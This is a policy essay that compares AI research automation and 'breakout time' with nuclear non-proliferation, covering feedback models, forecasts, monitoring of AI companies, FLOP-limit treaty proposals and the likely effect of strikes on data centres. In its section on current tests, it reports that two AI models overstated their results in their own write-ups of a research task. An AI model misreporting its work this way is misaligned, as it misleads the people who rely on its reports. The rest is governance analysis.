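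Chips are the closest match to centrifuges. Both are specialised machines that few companies can make, and both have a rated output, which for chips is measured in calculations per second rather than SWU per year. Analysts already convert different chips into a common unit, the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s (a data-centre chip). But unlike enrichment, which doubles when the number of centrifuges doubles, research may not double with the number of chips, because ideas can run short and some experiments take a fixed time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, assumes that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles its pace. Gan did not estimate that figure from data.

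Existing models resemble a uranium stockpile because a developer that starts from a strong model has less work left to do. But models are harder to remove than uranium, which Iran could ship abroad or dilute, because a model is a file that a thief can copy without the owner losing it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall them. Algorithms are even harder to take away because they are in papers and researchers' heads.

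The share of AI research that AI systems carry out is an appealing counterpart to enrichment level. Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, used a similar percentage for the whole economy. It asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. Suggested measures for AI research include how researchers spend their time and how much of the budget goes to capital such as chips, though one laboratory could score quite differently on the two.

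Even if the percentage of AI research that is automated could be measured perfectly, it would not indicate progress in the same way as an enrichment level. Suppose that research consists of tasks done one after another, and that AI does its share of them instantly. Automating 60% of the work then makes research at most 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% takes as long as before. The limit is ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%, so most of the speed-up comes in the last few per cent. Enriching uranium to 60%, by contrast, takes 97% of the work needed for weapon-grade material.

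The endpoint is the vaguest part of a breakout estimate for AI. Governments share the IAEA's 25 kg convention for nuclear breakout, but they have no equivalent for AI. The endpoint might be superintelligence, or a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Gan's model ends at AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Mazarr would presumably set the endpoint later than any of these, when a discovery becomes a usable weapon.

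### What feedback does to the division

Let $N$ be the years of progress still needed, counted at the pace of human researchers, and let $s$ be how many times faster AI systems do the research. If the speed-up stays constant, the time needed is

$$t = \frac{N}{s}$$

This is the same as the breakout formula. Hendrycks and colleagues give an illustration in which a decade of development fits into a year, so $N = 10$ and $s = 10$.

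A recursion, though, produces better AI researchers. To allow for that, let the speed-up grow with progress, so that after $p$ years' worth of progress the research runs at $s\,e^{gp}$ times human pace. Adding up the time for each small step gives

$$t = \int_0^N \frac{dp}{s\,e^{gp}} = \frac{1 - e^{-gN}}{gs}$$

Here $g$ is the strength of the feedback. At $g = 0.2$, each year's worth of progress makes research about 22% faster. As $g$ approaches zero, the formula reduces to $N/s$. A negative $g$ means that the difficulty of making new discoveries grows faster than the AI researchers' ability.

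The table is an illustration that assumes $N = 10$ and $s = 2$. None of its inputs is an estimate of real-world values.

| Feedback $g$ | Total time | Pace at the end, compared with humans | Time spent on the second half of the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 8.6 years | 0.7 times | 5.3 years |
| 0 | 5 years | 2 times | 2.5 years |
| 0.2 | 2.2 years | 15 times | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 1 year | about 300 times | 4 weeks |

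All four rows start with ten years of work to do and research running at twice human pace, so an inspector who counted every chip correctly on the first day could not tell which row applied.

With strong feedback, the amount of work remaining matters little. Doubling $N$ from 10 to 20 adds less than three days at $g = 0.5$, compared with five years with no feedback.

A centrifuge plant has no equivalent of $g$, because enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. Iran did develop better centrifuges, but its engineers had to design, build and install them, and inspectors could count the installed machines while they had access. Analysts disagreed about the output of Iran's early centrifuges, but they could at least check their estimates against years of production at a real plant.

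A constant $g$ is also a simplification, because feedback could be strong at first and then fade as research runs short of chips or ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this when they say that an intelligence explosion depends on improvements coming fast enough and not quickly leveling off.

### How long people expect a recursion to take

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, fears that rivals would have too little time to recognise a recursion and respond. He argues that the latest they could react is when a developer deploys AI systems capable of recursion. The monitoring and speed needed to react that late seem to him practically unattainable. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to him the view that a recursion would last "days to weeks", but his essay gives no figure. They reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which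 they consider plenty of time to respond.

Some of the best-known projections come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. The *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied its scenario *AI 2027*, starts from AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading company, only faster and more cheaply. It projected vast improvement over the following months to years, mainly through more efficient use of compute. The group has since replaced the model behind the forecast. Gan uses 18 months for the step from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. That figure also comes from the AI Futures Project, so it is not independent support for "months to years".

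They also start counting before recursion in the strict sense. An AI that writes all the code may still depend on people to choose the experiments and judge the results. Once those people were no longer needed, less than the full 18 months would remain.

Gan's 18-month scenario shows how Abecassis and his critics could both be right. Progress accelerates so much that development reaches the halfway point only after about 15 months. A rival that became certain of the recursion at that point would have about three months to respond. So an estimate of "months to years" is reassuring only if the rival notices early.

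The projections also shift considerably when forecasters revise their assumptions about feedback. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The forecast covers when automation arrives rather than how long a recursion would last, but both depend on AI's poorly measured effect on research speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has since given the end of 2028 as his median estimate for full automation of AI research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

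### What current tests measure

The evaluation organisation METR tracks models' "time horizons", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that horizons on its tasks, which are largely software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling rate held for another year, horizons would lengthen about tenfold.

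This is strong evidence that AI can take over a rapidly growing range of work, but it doesn't measure $g$. Horizons would lengthen even if people did all the research, because companies keep buying chips and finding better training methods. To isolate the feedback, researchers would need to know how fast progress would have been without AI's help, perhaps by comparing two similar laboratories, only one of which used AI. METR's measure also favours tasks with checkable answers, which much research lacks.

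Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a test closer to invention. As *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes, it asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

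Kirgis and colleagues found a similar division of labour in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

These results suggest that AI systems may now be much better at carrying out research than at coming up with methods or judging their findings. If so, the work left to humans still limits the pace, as in the arithmetic of 60% and 90% above. But one invention and two research questions are a small sample, and at METR's doubling rate a result from July is already old. The tests may well show when models become able to do this human part, but they cannot show how quickly research would accelerate after that.

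IFP's policy study *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* was written after AI company employees called for an option to slow automated research. It draws the same distinction, finding empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation but much less understanding of how far automation would accelerate AI capabilities.

### Proposals for an AI breakout time

Barnett and Scher (2025), two MIRI researchers, were using the term before most of this evidence existed. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they define breakout time as the time an actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited AI activity. Under "compute breakout time", they list as research questions how long China or North Korea would need to make a chip as good as an H100 in secret, and how long a state would need to build a hidden data centre. They do not answer these questions, and they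 also leave open how long breakout time ought to be.

Splitting the problem up this way helps because some stages have measurable durations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows 12 months. The paper gives these figures to help decide how much notice a country should give before leaving an agreement, so that the others can stay ahead of a newcomer that has just acquired enough chips. Four months' notice would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 treaties. The United States and China already have large data centres, so a breakout by either need not involve construction.

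#### Two to three years

A proposal posted online in September 2026, shortly before an expected summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, borrows directly from the JCPOA's one-year standard. It would let AI developers advance only to a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach gravely dangerous AI. That category includes full recursion and the ability to help carry out a biological attack.

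The author asks for a longer breakout time than Iran's one year because AI progress is harder to predict. Governments would still have time to react if an estimated three years turned out to be one, but they might not if an estimated one year turned out to be four months. Regulators could trade one limit against another, much as the JCPOA's negotiators did. In the author's example, permitting GPT-6 with a given number of chips might leave about the same breakout time as permitting an older model with twice as many. The example is hypothetical, because no formula exists for converting one limit into another.

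The proposal's author thought full recursion was only one to two years away, so the desired margin was already gone. The suggested remedy is to destroy the weights of the most advanced models, as Iran had to give up most of its enriched uranium. But developers could restart from the best models with published weights, which the author placed six to eight months behind the leaders. On those figures, destroying every better model would lengthen breakout to between 18 and 32 months. The actual time would probably be shorter, since developers would remember how they built the destroyed models. Limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the desired margin.

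#### A decade in hiding

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* estimates a much longer breakout time because it considers a much smaller project. The scenario, which Axios' *First look* (2026) dates to July 2026, recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to track nearly all AI chips and slow development together, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team therefore had to ask what a country could do with chips it had hidden.

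The scenario's supporting analysis, as quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) if it began a year before the deal. The estimate assumes that the United States finds no unambiguous evidence of the violation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer contributed to the scenario, says that a project with 1.5% of compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

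One reader asked why a hidden project would need ten years for work that openly racing laboratories might finish in about one. The team answered that compute drives progress and the hidden project has very little. In one branch of the scenario, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research, so the hidden project has one two-hundredth of the compute available to open research.

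Gan's assumption about compute allows a rough check. If research pace rises with the square root of compute, a project with one two-hundredth of the compute takes about 14 years to do a year's work. That agrees with the scenario, but the result depends heavily on how pace scales with compute. A year's work would take about six years if pace rose with the cube root of compute, and 200 years if it were proportional to compute. None of these figures includes feedback or any help from algorithms that leak from the open laboratories.

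Plan A restrains algorithms more tightly than chips because of these leaks. A member of the team said in the same discussion that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that the plan would build up "dry tinder", a huge stock of chips that a government could use for recursion if the agreement collapsed. Some readers of *AI 2040* would rather dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. One guessed that it would then take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train frontier models again.

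In Gan's model, Davidson's problem arises even when both countries keep to their agreement. The two countries pause with one six months behind the other. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Both keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months, and after two years the same work would take 5.74 months. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than it is worth once the follower could catch up in less than 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months. The exact figures depend on assumed inputs, but Iran shortened its breakout time in the same way, by adding centrifuges while it stayed below Netanyahu's red line.

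### A line at recursion or a line before it

If research must halt at recursion, the time left before a dangerous capability depends on the feedback. A rule that halts research six months or a year before that capability fixes the time instead, and the stage research may reach then depends on the feedback.

The earlier illustration begins at recursion, with ten years' worth of progress remaining and research moving at twice the human pace. The table shows how much of that progress could occur before a halt if other states needed six months or a year to respond.

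| Feedback $g$ | Progress allowed, keeping six months | Progress allowed, keeping one year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 9.6 of 10 years | 9.2 of 10 years |
| 0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | none: the halt must come before recursion |

Levi allowed about six months for economic pressure to work on Iran. If feedback is weak, a rival could wait until recursion was nearly finished and still have six months. If feedback is strong, the rival would have to act almost at the start to have that long, and by then it could no longer have the JCPOA's full year.

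Recursion is the easier line to describe, but Abecassis still expects no clear moment when it is crossed, because AI's contribution to research grows smoothly. He would rather draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accept the loss of some benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja keep recursion as their line but concede that it might prove too close to superintelligence. In that case, they say, the inspections MAIM calls for could help states enforce earlier lines with wider margins. A member of the *AI 2040* team says that starting Plan A a year before AI can do all coding looks very good to the team, while starting once AI can do all coding, or later, makes secret projects much more worrying.

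The drawback of an earlier line is that it would restrict AI-assisted research that companies already do and that no government now treats as a provocation. The line would also have to move earlier over time, because each improvement in chips or algorithms shortens the time from a given level of capability to a dangerous one. A limit that left two years when states agreed to it might leave one a few years later. The most workable version would probably limit the number of chips as well as the capability of models, with a margin wide enough to allow for a bad guess about $g$. The margin would still depend on a guess about AI research, and only the chip count would be as reliable as a count of centrifuges.

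## Can a rival see that recursion has begun?

A rival that counted every chip in a company's data centres could still miss the start of a recursion, because recursion begins when AI replaces people in choosing experiments and judging results. The same machines can run the same models before and after that change.

The states that attacked nuclear programs had physical things to watch. Iraq bought Osirak under a public contract, so Israel could follow the reactor's progress towards start-up. Stolen photographs of Al Kibar showed a reactor vessel, and satellite images later showed Syria finishing the pump house that would cool it. In Iran, inspectors measured the stock of uranium at a known enrichment level and reported the total every few months. Rivals could learn from this evidence how far the work had got, but not whether a government had decided to build a bomb.

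### What would change inside a company

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of the effects. Four of them come closest to showing that recursion has begun.

| Measure | Likely effect of recursion | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spent running the company's own AI agents | Rises relative to compute serving customers | Customer demand can shift the balance too |
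| Number of human researchers | Falls | So can a funding squeeze or a change of strategy |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Rises | Bigger training runs or dearer chips do the same |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | Expand to include launching large training runs | Written permissions may not match practice |

The list of permissions comes closest to the definition of recursion, but it would not change if a manager approved everything without reading it. Headcount could also mislead. Chan and colleagues expect human researchers to become more valuable before full automation, so a company might still be hiring them shortly before it no longer needs them.

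Outsiders can estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn, and total compute roughly from spending. Most of the other evidence is inside the company, which has commercial reasons to keep it secret. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A foreign threat to bomb the data centre would surely give them more reason to do so.

A more awkward problem is that the last step may be hard to detect. Suppose AI does everything except set the direction of research, and that remaining human job limits the pace of the rest. Automating it could accelerate progress dramatically while barely changing any of the measures. The last step in uranium enrichment is also small, but inspectors at Fordow detected particles enriched to nearly 84%. Nobody has a comparable test for whether humans or AI set a research agenda.

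### Detecting, proving and warning

A government that wants to deter recursion has to detect it, convince others that it has happened, and tell the rival beforehand what counts as recursion. In the nuclear cases, governments often did one of these without the others.

| Case | Detecting the activity | Proving it to others | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Easy, since the reactor was public | Governments disputed its purpose | Hints only |
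| Al Kibar, 2007 | Took about six years | American agencies were sure of the reactor but not of a weapons programme | No specific warning |
| Iran's 20% uranium, 2012–13 | Inspectors measured it | IAEA reports gave everyone the same figures | Netanyahu's speech at the UN |
| Iran's weapon work, 2025 | Israel said it had found some | American intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a bomb | No clear line |

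Proof may be the hardest of the three for recursion. The evidence would probably be internal messages or an employee's word, and publishing it could expose the source. The accused company could answer that its staff still approved every important result. President Bush would not bomb Al Kibar based on photographs alone, and a leader asked to attack a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would presumably be at least as hard to persuade.

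Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to shift as governments grasp what superintelligence would mean, which would make sabotage easier to justify. They may be right, but governments that agreed a recursion deserved a response would still have to determine whether one was under way.

### A line crossed by degrees

David Abecassis, in MIRI's critique of MAIM, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them require a red line that the rival must cross to take the unwanted action, that others can monitor, and that the deterrer can communicate clearly. He thinks recursion meets these conditions poorly, because a developer can hand research over to AI in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

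In his view, moving the line back to the development of models *capable* of recursion does not help much. A model trained to be a better programmer is probably a better AI researcher too, even if nobody intended that. A foreign government would have to judge such capabilities from a distance, when even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be good at. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training, for instance with software that lets it work as an agent.

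Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear attack, when a state can see the missiles coming and knows that a line has been crossed. A rival might also hide AI development underground or spread it over many sites. Delaney, writing alone, calls a nuclear strike a "discrete event" and recursion "quite fuzzy and continuous".

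This is a good objection to the MAD analogy, but Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with stopping Iran's bomb, not with answering a missile attack. Wildeford and Delaney address that comparison in a footnote, saying that building nuclear weapons is also a "quite clear and visible" line. In practice, that line has been much harder to see. American analysts misread China's nuclear plants in 1964, and in 2025 Israel and the United States disagreed about how to read Iran's weapon work.

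Iran also advanced in steps, from 3.67% enrichment to 20% and then to 60%, so gradual progress is an old problem for red lines. But unlike steps toward AI recursion, each of Iran's steps had a specific enrichment level, and inspectors were there to measure it for most of that time.

### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

In an AI Frontiers essay on observability, Jason Ross Arnold worries that a country could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. Or American spies might count the chips correctly but miss a powerful new model design.

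His example of a missed advance is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to build than comparable American models, partly because of better algorithms, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The advance soon became widely known because DeepSeek published the model, which a company attempting a secret recursion would not do.

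Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a recursion has a 2% chance of starting in a given month. A rival's spies would catch 90% of real ones, but they also raise a false alarm in 5% of the months when nothing has happened. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 27\%$$

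The spies could demand stronger evidence. If that cut the false alarm rate to 1% but made them miss half of real recursions, an alarm would be right about half the time.

A frightened government might attack without waiting for a more certain alarm. If it expects a rival's recursion to harm it ten times as much as launching an attack would, and trusts the attack to work, attacking minimizes its expected harm whenever the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being genuine. It would therefore act on the alarm with a 27% chance of being genuine, and nearly three-quarters of such attacks would hit a project that had not begun a recursion.

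Arnold thinks this pressure reinforces itself, since a state that expects to be attacked on suspicion has a reason to attack first. Spying may add to the tension, because a state can use the same intrusion to track a rival's progress and steal its methods. He also expects the two sides to have unequal knowledge of each other's progress. American laboratories have been lax about security, while Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate, although they publish more of their models.

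Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They are probably right about the cause, but MAIM would still have to work when visibility is poor.

### Inspections that depend on a threat

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use inspections as well as spying. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, which would help it tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves consumers.

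Abecassis calls this circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line if it cannot detect the crossing, and it could detect the crossing only through the inspections it is making the threat to obtain. It could instead threaten harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, but he thinks that would be unprecedented and that states would resist it as blackmail.

A state needs only enough visibility to make its first threat believable, and spying might provide that. Hendrycks and colleagues think an undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Inspectors could later confirm what the spies had found.

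Iran's case suggests that sanctions could also help a rival gain access for inspectors. Iran accepted its most extensive inspections under the JCPOA in return for sanctions relief, and other countries can impose sanctions without seeing inside a centrifuge hall. Military threats later had the opposite effect, and after the 2025 strikes Iran cited the danger of further attack as a reason to keep inspectors away. An AI company that feared bombing would have the same reason to conceal which building housed its research agents.

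Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect code and commands on site and report only whether the project complied, so no human inspector could leave with secrets. Arnold objected in 2025 that such tools did not exist and might arrive too late. The tools also would not solve the other difficulty, which is knowing which building to inspect.

### The replies against the record

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. They point out that people obey laws that use vague words such as "reasonable". Delaney gives a military example. Nobody has specified what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would respond.

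Syria's case counts against this reply. The Begin doctrine was a broad public warning that covered a Syrian bomb, yet about 20 years later Syria secretly started building a reactor. Iran's record is mixed. In 2013, Iran kept its stock of 20% enriched uranium gas just below Netanyahu's fairly exact limit. Under the vaguer warnings that followed, it accumulated enough 60% enriched uranium for nine or ten bombs, but it is not known to have built one. Israel's ambiguity or Khamenei's own caution might explain that restraint.

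An ambiguous red line works best when the conduct is visible. NATO can track a drone while deciding how to respond. With recursion, a government might be unsure both where the line was and what its rival had done.

Their second reply is that a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation without human help would "clearly" warrant disruption. It would, but a rival can only disrupt a project it knows about. Satellite images alone were not enough to identify the reactor at Al Kibar, and a data centre full of research agents may look much like one used to answer customers' questions.

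Spies might well get inside, as they did in the Syrian case. At Al Kibar, American intelligence had high confidence about what the site was but low confidence about its purpose, and spies inside an AI company might face a similar gap. They should be able to recognise thousands of AI agents at work fairly easily, but it will be harder to establish whether people are still directing them, because companies already use AI heavily under human direction. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's report that AI generates half of Google's new code.

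Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all else fails, the first acts of sabotage will show the rival that it has crossed a line. That works only if the rival recognizes the sabotage. But Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks that could pass for ordinary faults, because training runs often go wrong on their own. Such an attack might slow a project, but a developer who mistakes it for a bug won't learn that it has crossed a line.

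Iran did notice the explosion at Natanz in April 2021, and announced enrichment to 60% two days later. Syria's behavior after Israel's 2007 strike fits the reply better. Israel privately warned Assad not to build another reactor, and he is not known to have tried. But Israel sent that warning after destroying the whole project, and Syria had other reasons not to rebuild.

Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to keep talking about what they would find unacceptable. This proposal has the best nuclear precedent, because such talks produced the JCPOA, and Iran kept within its main limits for more than three years. The talks worked by turning a dispute about Iran's intentions into limits on how many kilograms of enriched uranium and how many centrifuges it could have.

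### Counting operations instead

A possible equivalent for AI is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a draft treaty built around limits on this number, with a coalition led by the United States and China.

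| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run from $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Chip cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

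Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold below the training compute of existing models to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was near the frontier in August 2025 and took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train.

The limits on training and on chips support each other. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated low-precision speed perform about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, so they would take a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train a modest model but would need a long time to break the ban.

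A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at the same efficiency, would reach the banned level in under three hours. Satellites can find a building that size, but only people or instruments inside could catch the violation in time. Scher and colleagues propose cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. They cite the IAEA, which has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

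Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that as violations need less compute, finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to become intractable.

With inspectors, a FLOP limit makes all three tasks easier. Everyone knows the limit beforehand, inspectors can check training records to see whether a company exceeded it, and nobody has to prove what the company intended. Bush wanted to know the purpose of the Syrian reactor, whereas inspectors enforcing the JCPOA could measure the uranium. But a state practising MAIM without its rival's consent would have no such inspectors. It could perhaps set a limit on the size of data centres from outside, but hardly on the number of operations in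 each training run.

A limit on training also doesn't cover recursion itself, because AI agents do research by running existing models, which is called inference. Scher and colleagues want to stop companies from training models that could automate research. They concede that once such models exist, the controls must extend to inference, where compliance is much harder to verify. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to matter. Models have since become much more capable, so a limit on new training already covers less of the danger.

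### How the limit goes stale

Better algorithms have historically cut the compute needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year, so a fixed FLOP limit permits more capable models every year. To hold the permitted capability constant, the limit would have to fall to $10^{24}/3^t$ FLOP after $t$ years, and the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink at the same rate.

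| Years after the agreement | Training ban | Largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{24}$ FLOP | 16 H100s |
| 1 | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 5 |
| 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 2 |
| 3 | $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ | less than 1 |

Within three years, inspectors would have to track individual chips. A breakthrough could suddenly make that period much shorter. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

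Uranium enrichment is easier to monitor than AI development, because the work needed to enrich 25 kg of uranium-235 to weapon grade does not fall by two-thirds every year. Netanyahu's limit on kilograms lost much of its value because Iran installed thousands more centrifuges, but inspectors could count those too. The JCPOA then capped both uranium and centrifuges, and restricted research on better centrifuges.

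Scher and colleagues likewise propose a ban on research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train. The comparison with centrifuges fails here because a better algorithm leaves nothing comparable to count. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster in the world.

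Some of this research would be easier to notice. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project would eventually need more chips. Scher also estimates that only some tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to interview many of them and offer rewards to whistleblowers. But these measures help mainly while people do the research. AIs that do research are easy to copy and much harder to find, although inspectors could monitor them more closely than anyone would accept for humans. A ban on research would therefore again require inspectors to know who or what is doing the work, which the FLOP limit was meant to make unnecessary.

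A countable limit might be more useful as a trigger for inspection than for attack. The draft treaty provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection requires the consensus of a council that includes the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. That rule would need to change. When the IAEA found uranium particles enriched to 84% at Fordow, its access let it check Iran's explanation. A government with the same reading but no inspectors might have concluded that Iran was breaking out.

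## What would an attack on an AI project achieve?

Suppose a government is sure a rival has begun a recursion, and decides to attack. It could probably wreck some data centres. Whether the research stopped would depend on what the rival had left. An AI project is likely to keep more than a nuclear programme would, because trained models and the methods behind them are information, which a developer can copy to another building.

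### What survives

| Part of the project | Nuclear programme | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Israel destroyed reactors that Iraq and Syria never replaced | Data centres are easy to hit, but the fastest took only about four months to build |
| Equipment | Iran lost nearly 22,000 centrifuges and may have kept others | Chips at other sites survive, and factories keep making more |
| Material | Iran's 60% uranium, which inspectors can no longer account for | Model weights survive if one copy exists elsewhere |
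| Knowledge | Iraq's scientists went on to a larger secret programme | Algorithms survive in code, papers and researchers' heads |

David Abecassis bases his argument on the last two rows. A developer whose data centre burns down can restart from a saved copy of the model or move the work to another site, so Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a rival's project but not stop the rival from reaching its goal. Iran's uranium, by contrast, could be in only a limited number of places, and if bombs buried part of it, Iran had no duplicate.

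Hendrycks and colleagues focus on the first two rows. Large data centres are expensive and exposed, and hardening them would be slow. A site that uses a gigawatt of electricity must also shed a gigawatt of heat, which makes it difficult to bury. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, emphasises the number of sites instead. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he contrasts the enrichment plants a bomb requires with the computing power for AGI, which is spread over dozens of sites and growing daily.

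An attack might well set back AI recursion more than it would a laboratory staffed by people, because the AI systems doing the research can't run without chips. Destroying the chips removes the workforce along with the equipment, at least until the developer finds other chips. A nuclear programme lacks this weakness because its researchers are human. Saddam, for example, could take a physicist out of prison and set him to work on a bomb.

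### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

Iran showed that data centres are vulnerable to attack in March 2026, when it struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for the American and Israeli bombing. According to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, such sites are protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles. Joe Dominguez, the chief executive of the power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out.

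The strikes are much weaker evidence about whether an attack could stop frontier research. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations interprets them as a message about the consequences of fighting Iran, rather than an attempt to halt an AI project. Iran also hit only a few sites, while the United States alone had nearly 3,000 more data centres planned or under construction in late 2025. Testing how well MAIM's threat works would require a leading developer to lose most of its chips at once.

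An attack may do its longer-term damage to investment. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg, told Axios that the bet on the Gulf as a major AI hub looked unwise in hindsight. If investors elsewhere reached the same conclusion after an attack, a developer would struggle to replace what it had lost unless its government paid.

### How long a delay would be

A model posted online in July 2026 estimates how much the United States or China could delay the other by destroying its chips. Khoja, Abecassis and Delaney, who disagree about MAIM, all gave the author feedback. The model combines a forecast of growth in AI chips with the AI Futures Project's work on how compute speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. It then removes some of a country's chips and compares how long that country takes to reach superintelligence with and without the attack. It assumes that the attacked country keeps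 racing and pays for new data centres on schedule.

Destroying data centres alone turns out to achieve little, even when the attack eliminates 90% of a country's chips. The reason is growth. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's example, then three-quarters of the chips a country will have in a year are ones it does not have yet. Let $T$ be the doubling time, $f$ the share of chips destroyed and $M$ the amount of compute the project needs, as a multiple of what the country has today. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, then

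$$\text{delay} = T \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{f}{M}\right)$$

With $T = 6$ months, $f = 0.9$ and $M = 10$, the delay is about three weeks. The table extends this calculation to attacks on chip factories, assuming that the attacks cut the supply of new chips by 90% and that nobody repairs the damage.

| What the attack destroys | Delay if the project needs today's compute | Twice today's compute | Ten times today's compute |
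|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed chips | 6 months | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 90% of chip production | none | 15 months | 19 months |
| Both | 20 months | 20 months | 20 months |

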